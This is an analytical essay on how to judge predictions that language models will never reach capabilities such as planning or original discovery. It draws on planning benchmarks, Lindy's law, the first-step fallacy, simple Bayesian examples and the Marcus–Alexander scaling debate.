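# How to argue that language models will never reach a capability they already partly show

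## What a prediction of "never" says

Since large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, came into wide use, people have predicted that they will never acquire certain capabilities, such as planning, proving new theorems or carrying out research. Often the models can already do these things in part. Anyone who makes such a prediction then has to name a barrier that will stop future progress but didn't stop the progress so far, which is hard to do.

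Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that LLMs cannot plan by themselves. They used "planning" to mean finding a sequence of allowed actions that leads from a formally described situation to a goal. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. That share fell further when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, which doesn't affect an ordinary planning program. They also gave a reason to expect the failure to last. A system that takes constant time to produce each piece of text, they wrote, cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own.

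Newer models do much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains and checked every proposed plan with a separate program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without tools, solved 245 of them. The best conventional planner in the comparison, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, and GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231. However, its results varied by domain, from all 45 problems in one to only 16 of 45 in another, and it used orders of magnitude more energy than the planner.

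Whether this refutes the 2024 claim depends on exactly what the claim was. Working that out requires knowing a little about how these systems work.

### How a language model is built and used

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with, in this case, billions of adjustable numbers. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm uses enormous amounts of text to adjust the numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Formally, training minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right token. To produce text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Researchers call this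 loop "auto-regressive".

Most models that the public uses have had further training, in which developers adjust the network on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Since about 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a program can check. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek turned its V3 model into the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek gave V3 many hard problems, then trained it to do more of what it had done when its answer was right and less of what it had done when its answer was wrong. This phase rewards correct answers, whether or not any human ever wrote them down. So an argument that starts from "it only predicts what people would write" describes the first phase of training and may not describe the finished system.

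The network does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is. A model that must answer a yes-or-no question in a single token gets one token's worth of computation. If it first writes a thousand tokens of working, called a chain of thought, it gets about a thousand times as much, and each step can build on earlier ones. Users could already ask a model to think step by step, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 learned through reinforcement learning to do so at length before answering.

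Finally, there is the harness, the ordinary software around the model. It can pass the model's output to a search engine, run code the model writes, return the results as text, keep notes between steps and let the model try again after a failure. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a harness in which the model suggests plans and a reliable external checker sends them back until one passes. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that this arrangement solved 82% of a subset of their block-stacking problems. The best ordinary model working alone solved 62.6% of the full set.

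### Four parts of the claim

"Language models will never plan" does not specify which class of systems it covers, what "plan" means, what a system must do to count as planning, or how much time or resources are allowed.

Much of the planning dispute is about which systems count as LLMs. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, its preview version solved 97.8% of the 600 small block-stacking problems on which earlier models had struggled. Valmeekam and colleagues, all three of whom had also co-written the earlier paper, concluded that o1 was a different kind of system, a "large reasoning model" or LRM, and that LLMs still couldn't plan. Corrêa and colleagues count GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as LLMs, and by that definition LLMs have begun to plan rather well.

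The narrower usage has some justification. OpenAI itself presented o1 as the start of a new series, and Kambhampati and colleagues had already remarked in a footnote that anyone who appeals to chain of thought is changing the original prompt or training. But narrowing the class makes the prediction less interesting. If "LLM" excludes any model trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, "LLMs will never plan" may well be true, but it gives no information about those models. A reader who took the 2024 paper's title as a forecast about chatbots in general would have been wrong.

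The capability also needs a definition, because a claim about whether models can plan may be right in one sense of the word and wrong in another. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether a model can find some valid plan. Finding a shortest plan is harder, and by their account conventional planners still hold a decisive advantage there. Recognising that no plan exists is a separate task. Valmeekam and colleagues altered 100 problems to make them unsolvable; o1-preview recognised 27 as unsolvable and wrote complete plans, which could not work, for 54. People also use the word more loosely, as when they ask chatbots for wedding plans. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that a plan nobody means to execute step by step can look fine while hiding conflicts between its parts.

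A prediction of "never" also depends on where the bar is set. Gemini solved 245 problems, or 68% of the set, which is enough to clear the bar if it is the best conventional planner's total score, but Gemini fell short of that planner in four of the eight domains. Valmeekam and colleagues care about a stricter bar, a guarantee that the answer is correct, and no model meets it without something checking its output. No human planner meets it either, so failing to meet it can't show that models lack an ability that people have.

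A prediction of "never" is most ambitious about time and resources, because it covers every future date and every budget, while the evidence always comes from one date and one budget. In the tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, o1-preview cost $42.12 per hundred problems and GPT-4 cost $1.80. Fast Downward, a free conventional planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. These figures are a strong reason not to pay for o1-preview to stack blocks, but they aren't evidence about whether a language model can do it. The researchers also suspected that the preview version had a cap on its reasoning tokens. If so, the cap may have caused some of its failures.

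### Four strengths of claim

Even with the parts settled, people use "never" for claims of quite different strength. Applied to planning, they are:

1. Impossible in principle: no language model can plan, whatever data, computing power or money goes into it.
2. Unaffordable in practice: some language model could plan, but only at a cost that nobody will pay.
3. Not by scale alone: larger versions of today's models, trained in the same way, won't plan, though a new method might change that.
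4. Not soon: language models won't plan before some stated date.

If planning is impossible in principle for a class of systems, the claims about cost and missing methods follow for that class. Those claims don't establish impossibility, because costs can fall and someone may find the missing method. Impossibility therefore needs its own kind of support. Carlini points out that no tower or hot air balloon will reach the moon, and that physics explains why. He knows of no comparable law for language models, only limits that people have proposed and later had to revise. He also insists on the difference between "can not" and "currently do not", which people often lose sight of.

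Showing that current models lack something needed for a capability doesn't show that language models will never reach it. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, asks whether a model with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity. He divides reasoning into induction (finding patterns in data), deduction (deriving consequences from premises) and abduction (inventing a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact). Models have mastered induction and are fast mastering deduction, he says, but they are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap to new axioms. His conclusion is milder, answering no for current models. He proposes adding world models, which are simulated environments where a system can act and see what happens. This proposal implies that scale alone won't suffice, and his historical case study, if one accepts it, supports nothing stronger. Whether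 a language model joined to such a simulator would still count as a language model depends on how the class is defined.

A claim that language models will never reach a capability can also be mistaken for a claim about when AI will reach it. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander responds to this inference. Some people argue that because language models can never amount to artificial general intelligence, it is too far off to worry about. Alexander grants the premise for the sake of argument. The transformer, the network design behind today's models, is nine years old. Using the rule of thumb that a period tends to last about as long again as it already has, he estimates a 25% chance of an equally important invention within three years. The rule is crude, but his objection holds even if one rejects the number, because anyone who infers a late date from a missing invention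 should estimate how long the invention will take.

Retellings sometimes drop the qualification. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote a post describing what models had done in mathematics so far. He expected them to keep improving quickly and made no claim about what they would never do. Another outlet summarised his post as top mathematicians calling LLMs strong calculators but poor creative thinkers. The essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) places current models nowhere near experienced academic mathematicians, but it limits its forecast to the short term and lists new results that models had produced that summer. Neither Gowers's post nor this essay is enough to support a prediction of "never" in mathematics.

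### Three ways of partly having a capability

"The models already do it in part" is ambiguous too.

If a model solves the same problem on three of ten attempts, it can produce the right answer, so the barrier has to be something that keeps it from doing so reliably.

Or it may succeed on easier cases. The 600 small problems that o1-preview nearly all solved had three to five blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave it 110 problems with six to twenty blocks, which needed plans of at least 20 steps, and its score dropped from 97.8% to 23.63%. Most of the successes were on problems that needed fewer than 28 steps. Here a defender of "never" needs a barrier that grows with the size of the problem, and some account of why it sits where it does. (Corrêa and colleagues found that later models could write valid plans of more than 200 steps, so this one had moved.)

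A model may also succeed at only one component of the task. Kambhampati and colleagues split planning into knowing the relevant facts about actions and their effects, and assembling those facts into a plan whose steps don't interfere with each other. They granted that models were good at the first but denied that they could do the second. Zahavy divides scientific discovery in a similar way, with abduction as the missing component. This type of argument can hold however much models improve at the components they already have, but only if the missing component is separate from those and models have none of it.

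GPT-4's overall score of 12% could mean that it solved an easy eighth of the problems every time, or that it solved any given problem about one time in eight. These possibilities would need different explanations, and telling them apart requires repeating the same problems and also varying their difficulty.

### The already-achieved problem

Suppose someone argues that language models will never do a certain thing because they have, and always will have, a feature that makes it impossible. The already-achieved problem arises when the same reasoning implies that models can't do something they already do. The reasoning must then contain a mistake, so it no longer supports the prediction, even if the prediction is true.

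The argument from constant time per token holds that GPT-3.5 can't reason its way to a plan because it does a limited amount of computation for each token. But the later reasoning models have the same limit, and they have solved long planning problems. The premise is correct for a single token, but the conclusion about the whole answer doesn't follow, because a chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens. One could reply that the newer models find their plans by some means other than reasoning, but that claim needs its own evidence.

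Carlini lists several limits of this sort that readers might believe in, and marks three of them as already partly wrong. The first is that models can't learn from a handful of examples, but OpenAI's o3 solved puzzles in the ARC-AGI test, where the solver must infer a hidden rule, from fewer than four. The second is that a model can't surpass the data it learned from, but models trained on the chess games of weak players have played better than anyone in those games. This refutes the general principle that the argument relied on, though it doesn't show that models can outdo their training data in physics. The third is finite computational depth, and the counterexample is chain of thought. Carlini does not mark a fourth limit, that models can't generate new knowledge, as wrong, but he complains that it is very hard to state precisely. He expects progress to hit a limit but admits that he has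 no idea what it will be.

Zahavy's argument handles this problem better than most, because he grants what models can do and places the barrier elsewhere. But the problem still arises to a lesser degree. Zahavy himself says that the ARC puzzles require an abductive leap to the most plausible explanation, and by Carlini's account a model had made some progress on them by early 2025. Zahavy answers that the puzzles leave out physical sensation and simulation, which he thinks drove Einstein's insight. To support his argument, he would then have to show that discovery requires simulation.

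Predictions like these are older than language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) discussed "Arguments from Various Disabilities", in which the objector grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but adds that "you will never be able to make one to do X". Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humour, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He noted that people usually offered no support for these statements, and thought that most of them came from generalising. A person has seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each useless outside the narrow purpose it was built for, and concludes that machines must be like that.

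Turing's point is stronger because he identified what the sample had in common. He thought many of the limitations were associated with the very small storage capacity of most machines. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare. He considered the complaint that machines lack variety in their behaviour to be just another way of saying that they lack storage, and storage was about to become plentiful.

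The planning studies partly fit Turing's diagnosis. Kambhampati and colleagues tested GPT-3, InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the choice of model made little difference. These models differed in many ways, but none had the intensive training for reasoning that o1 introduced, and Corrêa and colleagues think such training probably explains the leap to GPT-5. But Kambhampati and colleagues, unlike Turing's objectors, gave a reason besides the pattern. Turing's warning applies to optimists too. He thought the works of mankind were poor material for induction in general, and rising test scores also come from machines that people happen to have built.

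Turing did approve of one cautious way of making such a claim. Ada Lovelace had written in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything. The physicist Douglas Hartree, quoting her a century later, added only that the machines built or planned at the time did not seem to have the property of thinking for themselves. Turing agreed with Hartree, and read him as meaning that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to believe that machines had this property. That claim is about particular machines and rests on the evidence available at a particular date, so nothing a later machine does can refute it.

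## Who owes the explanation

Hartree could stop at the evidence he had because he made no claim about later machines. Someone who says that language models will never do something goes beyond the evidence and owes a reason. But people who expect models to keep improving also go beyond the evidence, and the two sides disagree about who has to justify their claim first.

Scott Alexander puts the burden of explanation on the doubters in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026. He is answering the popular remark that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, S-shaped curves that look exponential early on and then flatten. Cases in an epidemic follow a sigmoid because the disease runs out of people to infect. Alexander agrees that nothing grows forever, but he objects that the remark doesn't specify when or at what height the curve will flatten, so no one can use it to predict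 whether AI will flatten out before or after it reaches a particular capability.

Alexander lists forecasters who expected a trend to level off too early. UN demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. Solar power forecasters, and a Wharton team that fitted curves to AI capabilities in early 2026, also expected growth to slow too soon. He chose these cases because they were embarrassing, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. He also gives an example of a trend that did level off. The airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since ramjets reached their limit.

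Alexander argues that anyone who claims the trend will never reach some level has to do one of two things. They can model what drives the trend, with figures for things like data centre growth and algorithmic progress, and say where existing models go wrong. Or they can treat AI progress as a black box, in which case they have to say why they reject the usual default for a trend that nobody understands. For him, that default is Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably go on for about as long as it already has. He applies the same rule to the transformer.

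### Deriving Lindy's law

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) recounts that the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law after an anecdote about comedians' careers, set in Lindy's deli. The easiest derivation comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993), who starts by assuming that there is nothing special about the moment when you observe a process.

Suppose the process is *T* years old and has *R* years left. If you have come across it at a random point in its life, the fraction of its life already over, *T*/(*T* + *R*), is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The process lasts more than *t* further years exactly when that fraction is below *T*/(*T* + *t*). A number picked evenly between 0 and 1 falls below *T*/(*T* + *t*) with probability *T*/(*T* + *t*), so

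P(the process lasts at least *t* more years) = *T*/(*T* + *t*).

Setting *t* equal to *T* gives one half. Alexander's example is a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. You would be amazed to see it erupt within the hour if the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, but not if it was ten minutes ago.

This derivation gives the right odds for someone who doesn't yet know *T*, but keeping those odds after learning *T* requires a further assumption. Gott's other derivation supplies one by assuming that you begin with no idea of the timescale, so that a lifespan of any order of magnitude is equally likely. Ord derives the rule another way, which I find more natural for technology.

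If the process has a fixed but unknown risk of ending each year, every year it survives is evidence that the risk is small. Your estimate of its remaining life therefore goes up, even if the process isn't getting any sturdier, and in the long run the estimate follows the same formula.

Alexander's figures are correct. A seven-year-old trend has a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of ending within two years. If nine years have passed since the last great invention, the chance of another within three years is 3/12, or 25%.

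He makes one slip when he writes that a seven-year trend should continue for another seven years "on average". Seven years is the median. The mean is infinite, because the sum of *T*/(*T* + *t*) over all future years grows without limit. Ord describes another version of the law in which the mean remaining life equals the age, and the chance of lasting *t* more years is the square of *T*/(*T* + *t*). On that version, a seven-year trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life is only 2.9 years. Anyone who quotes 22% is therefore assuming the median version.

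Gott tested his method on the 44 Broadway plays that were running when his paper came out. The method gave each play a 95% chance of running for another 1/39 to 39 times its current age. By 2016, 42 of the plays had closed, all within that range. The range is so wide that this result is less impressive than it sounds. For a trend that has lasted seven years, it runs from about two months to 273 years.

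Philosophers have mostly objected to Gott's exact probabilities. Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, find problems in the details of his argument but defend the idea that, in many circumstances, an older process is likely to last longer. *Against the Copernicans* (2007), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, criticizes any attempt to derive exact probabilities from so little data. Alexander can give up the exact probabilities without losing much, because he mainly needs the weaker point that several years of steady progress are no reason to expect it to stop now.

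### What Lindy's law leaves open

To use the formula, someone has to decide when the trend began. Alexander uses seven years because people usually date the "scaling era" from 2019, and he calls that choice arbitrary. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, his companion essay of the same month, lists several other landmarks that could serve. The results differ a lot:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it lasts 10 more years |
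|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 11% | 62% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 18% | 47% |
| The "scaling era" (2019) | 7 years | 22% | 41% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 33% | 29% |
| Chain of thought at scale (2024) | 2 years | 50% | 17% |

The right row depends on what one thinks is driving progress. If models now improve mainly because of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the relevant trend is recent and the bottom row is the right one. If each method is just the latest way of turning more computing power into better results, the trend is much older. But anyone who can say which is true already has a partial explanation of AI progress, and is no longer treating AI as a black box.

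Lindy's law also estimates only how long a trend will last, while a prediction of "never" is about how far it will go. A quantity can rise every year and still stay below a ceiling, as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on stays below 1. If a capability is ten years away at the current pace, a seven-year trend has only a 41% chance, by Lindy's law, of lasting that long. So a sceptic could accept Alexander's default and still bet against the trend reaching a distant level.

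However, that bet would fall well short of "never", because a 59% chance that the trend breaks within ten years doesn't imply a 59% chance that the capability stays out of reach. A trend can end by slowing down or speeding up, and progress can resume after a stop. Alexander counts three or four generations of engine behind the airspeed record, each of which reached its limit before something better replaced it.

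Finally, the formula is only right for someone who knows nothing else. Ord says it does badly on human lifespans. It gives a 90-year-old woman an even chance of living to 180. People do know some things about AI, including what it costs. One participant in the discussion of *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast on the forum LessWrong, expects companies to reach the limit of what they can spend around 2030, unless AI itself speeds up progress. Scaling would then slow to the pace at which chips improve. If that is right, a slowdown is much more likely around 2030 than the formula implies.

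Alexander says the best method is to understand the process, and he offers Lindy's law to people who don't trust anyone's model of it. The law works well against someone who is sure that progress will stop but has no such model. If they do have one, the argument has to be about that model.

### From "not with language models" to "far off"

Alexander also uses Lindy's law in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* to argue against people who think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be far off because language models will never reach it. AGI is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

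He thinks the expected wait depends on how big the missing invention is. His 25% chance within three years is for an invention as big as the transformer. If AGI needs one as big as deep learning itself, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of about five years or less. By his account, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

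One objection is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so the next one should take longer. Alexander replies that fields also attract more researchers, which tends to keep the gaps between advances about the same. This reply is hard to reconcile with Lindy's law, because a long wait so far doesn't predict a long wait to come if inventions arrive at a known, steady rate. Still, assuming a steady rate hardly changes the estimate, since an average of one such invention every nine years would give a 28% chance of one within three years. A bigger problem is that his list has no inventions between 1967 and 2010. At one every 43 years, the chance of one within three years is 7%.

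He also considers the delay between an invention and its use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he says most of that time went into building bigger systems, and companies now have the computing power.

The argument is weakest in assuming that an invention as important as the transformer would be the one AGI needs. If there is an even chance that it is, the 25% falls to about 12%. One breakthrough may also not be enough, a point raised in the discussion of *A Bear Case*. Both possibilities lower the chance of an early date, but they don't make it negligible.

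None of this counts against the claim about language models themselves. If someone builds AGI in 2030 by a completely different method, the prediction that language models would never reach it could still be true.

### The first-step fallacy

Alexander takes the trend for granted and asks the doubter why it should stop. One could instead ask why anyone thinks the trend leads to the capability.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked this of AI researchers in the 1960s and accused them of a "first step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, took up the phrase. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) points out that calling something a first step already assumes that there is a successful last step. Early success doesn't justify that assumption, because there may be a serious problem ahead that nobody has noticed.

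The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied the point to modern systems. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argues that when people see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area, they often assume the whole field is that much closer to general AI. She quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

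This worry has some historical basis. Mitchell records that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the 1980s, companies and governments invested large sums in expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists. These systems were useful in narrow areas but failed in unfamiliar situations, and adding more rules didn't fix this.

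But Mitchell's history also includes an approach that stalled and then recovered. The neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s did well on simple examples but failed to scale up to complex problems. In 1995, someone could have cited years of disappointing results to argue that they never would. From about 2010 they did scale up, thanks to much more data, faster chips and better training methods. While an approach is stuck, it isn't easy to tell whether it will stay stuck or recover a couple of decades later.

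The monkey comparison is persuasive because we already know that trees are too short for anyone to reach the moon by climbing them. We don't know that language models have a similar limit, so a sceptic who uses the comparison still has to say what the limit is. Mitchell and Dreyfus have a candidate, common sense, and the case for "never" would have to rest on an argument about that. Dreyfus also wrote in 2012 that there was no reason to think AI was even possible. The first-step fallacy can't support a claim that strong, since a lack of proof that a project will succeed is not evidence that it will fail.

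Sceptics have also been careless about specific limits. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

### What justifies the induction?

A more careful version of the challenge appears in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between Tsvi and Abram, who both work on AI risk. Tsvi asks why others are confident that AGI will arrive within about ten years, but he doesn't claim that AI progress will stop. He takes their argument to be that AI systems keep succeeding at new tasks, so they will soon succeed at truly novel and creative ones too, even if they currently do much worse at those. He asks what justifies this induction.

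He himself thinks a powerful mind requires many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormously long search, and he thinks humans have found only a few. If he is right, success at familiar tasks is weak evidence of how many ideas are still missing.

Abram first answered that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. He compared GPT-1 in 2018 to an elementary-school pupil, GPT-3 in 2020 to a high-school student and GPT-4 in 2023 to an undergraduate, and asked why the progression should stop at professor. Tsvi replied that the models learn from text that humans wrote, so one might expect them to stop at human level. Abram agreed that this defeated his argument as he had stated it.

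He then gave a better one, based on how developers train the models. A model that only imitates human text can do no better than the text people can supply in quantity. Training on human ratings raises that limit to what people can recognise as good, which is often better than what they can produce. Training on problems with checkable answers raises it again, because no human has to supply or judge the solution. Developers made these two changes in about two years, and Abram expects them to find more.

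One could dispute each of these claims, but they are the right kind of claim because they explain why progress went past one expected stopping point and give a reason to think it might go past another. They don't show that developers will find every idea they need. Mateusz, an audience member, objected that even if Abram has an answer to every shortcoming Tsvi names, he should expect others that nobody has named yet. Abram replied that developers who fail can try again. That is a good reply to someone who says "never", but it gives less support to an early date, since trying again takes time.

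Abram also admits how uncertain this is. His median estimate of when superintelligence will arrive has moved between less than ten years and decades away, depending on whom he had been talking to.

### Ten levels and a possible barrier

How much should past success count, then? The following example is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Suppose ten levels lead to some capability. Before language models make any progress, you think there is a 50% chance that one of the levels is a barrier they can't pass. You have no idea which, so you give each level a 5% chance of being the barrier. Models then pass the first six.

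Originally there was a 50% chance of no barrier and a 20% chance of a barrier at one of the last four levels. The other 30% has been ruled out. The chance that a barrier lies ahead is now 20/70, or 29%, and the chance that it is at the next level is 5/70, or 7%. So reaching the top is more likely than it was at the start, although the next level is also slightly more likely to be the barrier.

This combination is common in searches, though it seems odd. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. In the AI example, the barrier is the letter and each level passed is an empty drawer.

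Changing the assumptions shows where the two sides disagree:

- If you were 90% sure of a barrier at the start, you should still be 78% sure after six levels. The record counts against you, but it doesn't settle the matter.
- If you had an independent reason to place the barrier in the last two levels, you should still think there is a 50% chance of one. Passing the first six was what you expected either way.
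- If there are really a thousand levels, passing six lowers the chance of a barrier only from 50% to 49.8%.

The last case is the first-step fallacy expressed in numbers. Dreyfus and Tsvi can accept every success that Alexander points to and still say that these successes cover a tiny part of the distance. To answer them, an optimist needs a reason to think the remaining distance is short, and more examples of levels already passed won't be enough.

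A defender of "never" should want to be in the middle case. But the reason for placing the barrier near the top can't depend on how capable models currently are. If someone puts the barrier at level seven because models have passed level six, then moves it to level eight when they pass seven, no amount of progress could count against the prediction.

### What each side owes

Someone who predicts "never" needs to identify a barrier, give a reason to think it is permanent, and explain why it allowed the progress so far. Pointing out that all trends end, or that early success guarantees nothing, does none of this. In the ten-level example, a person with no reason to place the barrier high up can be 95% sure of it after six levels only if they were 98% sure before the first.

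Someone who predicts that models will reach the capability by a certain date owes an explanation of what the trend measures, why the capability lies on it and how far away it is. Lindy's law can't provide that explanation, though it is a reason not to assume that the trend is about to end.

In practice, the two sides don't owe equal explanations, because a person can reject "never" without predicting success. They only need to think success has a real chance, even if they expect progress to be slow or have no idea when success will come. In the ten-level example, even the person who is still 78% sure of a barrier leaves a 22% chance that there isn't one, which is far too high to justify "never".

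## Testing the argument against what models already do

One can test a claimed barrier to future progress by applying the argument's premises to earlier models and tasks, and seeing whether they would have ruled out something that has since happened. This backward test takes little effort because the results are already known, and it often shows that the argument rules out something models can already do, before anyone has to argue about the next model.

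### How to run the test

1. Write down the premise that does the work, without mentioning the capability in dispute. If someone argues that models will never do research because they only recombine what they have read, the premise is that they only recombine what they have read.
2. List earlier tasks to which the premise applies equally.
3. Look up what happened on those tasks.
4. If models succeeded where the premise implied failure, withdraw the premise, amend it, or dispute the success.

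Choosing the tasks for the list takes most of the judgement. A defender can fairly leave out a task if the premise explains why that task is different. For example, a model that only recombines its training text could reproduce a textbook proof, so the list should include proofs that nobody had written before but not textbook ones.

It is sometimes right to dispute a model's success, for example because the model may have seen the answers in training. Researchers guard against this by altering old problems or writing new ones, especially in mathematics. Withdrawing a premise doesn't require giving up the prediction, which may still be true for some other reason.

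Amending the argument after a counterexample takes more care. Suppose a critic says that a language model can't add three-digit numbers because it only matches patterns, and then a model adds them. If the critic now says that it can't add four-digit numbers for the same reason, only the claim has changed. The premise doesn't explain why a model could add three-digit numbers but not four-digit ones.

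The critic could instead say that a model does a limited amount of arithmetic per token, so it will fail at long sums when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can write out the working. This version explains the success, and it would be proved wrong if someone built a model that gets arbitrarily long sums right in a single token. An amendment is legitimate when it makes a new prediction that could be proved wrong in this way. It may still weaken the critic's case, because it no longer predicts failure for a model that can write out its working.

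### The failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020, Gary Marcus published a list of simple prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 had continued absurdly. In its continuations, two trophies plus another one made five, and someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus concluded that what such systems learn from text is superficial and unreliable, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

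In June 2022, for *My Bet*, Alexander gave nine of these prompts to the latest version of GPT-3. He also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the published ones. GPT-3 got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strict the marking is. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had meanwhile published new failures from the original GPT-3. Alexander tried six of those on the newer version and scored it 4.5 out of six. He gave half a mark for its continuation of a story about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court, which included both a concession that this was not normally appropriate and excuses for it.

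Alexander saw a cycle in this. A critic says that some trivial task requires true intelligence, a bigger pattern-matcher does it, and the critic finds a slightly less trivial one. If the premise was that pattern-matchers can't do these tasks, it had failed the backward test twice.

Davis pointed out a flaw in the retest. Alexander had tried only prompts that the older model got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed any that the newer model had started getting wrong. This also creates a serious bias, because a model that gets each prompt right half the time will get about half of its failures right on a second run without having improved. When Davis ran the full set of questions, he found a smaller improvement and some backsliding. But the original set was biased too. Marcus and Davis had designed their questions to be hard, and had dropped any that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly.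 So we can't use either set to estimate how often GPT-3 made mistakes of this kind.

Marcus's main reply, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, was that his argument had never depended on the particular examples. He accepted that the models had become more likely to answer correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change" because they still lacked cognitive models of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander refused the bet because he also expected them to find many.

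That bet was a poor test because both men's views predicted the same result. Alexander made a similar point about GPT-2 in his next essay, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. Alexander guessed 100 trillion for the human brain, though he called the guess irresponsible. By that guess, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned somewhat better. Someone who thinks only size matters would have expected this.

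Marcus objected that Alexander had made him sound as if he claimed proof. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus wrote that he weighs evidence, and that the failures of such expensive systems are evidence for looking at alternatives. That correction is fair, so he was not strictly predicting "never". But an observation is evidence for a view only if it is more likely when the view is true than when it is false. Small models would make silly mistakes whether or not scaling works, so their mistakes were weak evidence against scaling, even if he was right about it.

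Alexander also acknowledged the limits of his own retest. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, couldn't keep track of where it was in a conversation. If a later version had fixed that, a critic could still have said, correctly, that it had nothing like human intelligence. Fixing every example on a list shows that the examples were poor support for the claim they were meant to illustrate, but it doesn't refute the claim.

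He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old girl, who scored 73%, against 63% for GPT-3. If absurd answers prove that a system has no model of the world, then she had none either. One child and a handful of questions can't establish much about how children reason, but the comparison shows that anyone defending the argument needs to say which absurd answers reveal a missing ability rather than a weak one.

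### Tasks for GPT-10

Alexander and Marcus then quantified their disagreement. Much of it concerned symbol manipulation, the application of explicit rules to symbols, as in logic and ordinary computer programs. Marcus has argued for decades for neurosymbolic systems, which combine symbol manipulation with neural networks.

| | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will need some further paradigm shift | 60% | 90% |
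| AGI will need symbol manipulation as part of the mix | at most 34% | 80% |

Alexander gave a 40% chance of AGI with no further paradigm shift, and a 66% chance of AGI that descends from GPT-3's kind of deep learning without a shift centred on symbolic systems. Marcus gave less than a 20% chance that scaling up existing kinds of neural network would be enough on its own.

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was struck that his and Pinker's probabilities differed so much less than their rhetoric. Both thought a paradigm shift more likely than not, and neither held that scaling would work or that it never would.

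The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose essay Aaronson hosted, thought people were confusing two questions. One is whether the human mind works like GPT-3. Pinker thought it doesn't, partly because GPT-3 had needed half a trillion words, about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. He regarded the blunders that Marcus and Davis collected as scientific probes of this question. Later successes don't count against him on this question, because a machine can match a human ability while working differently.

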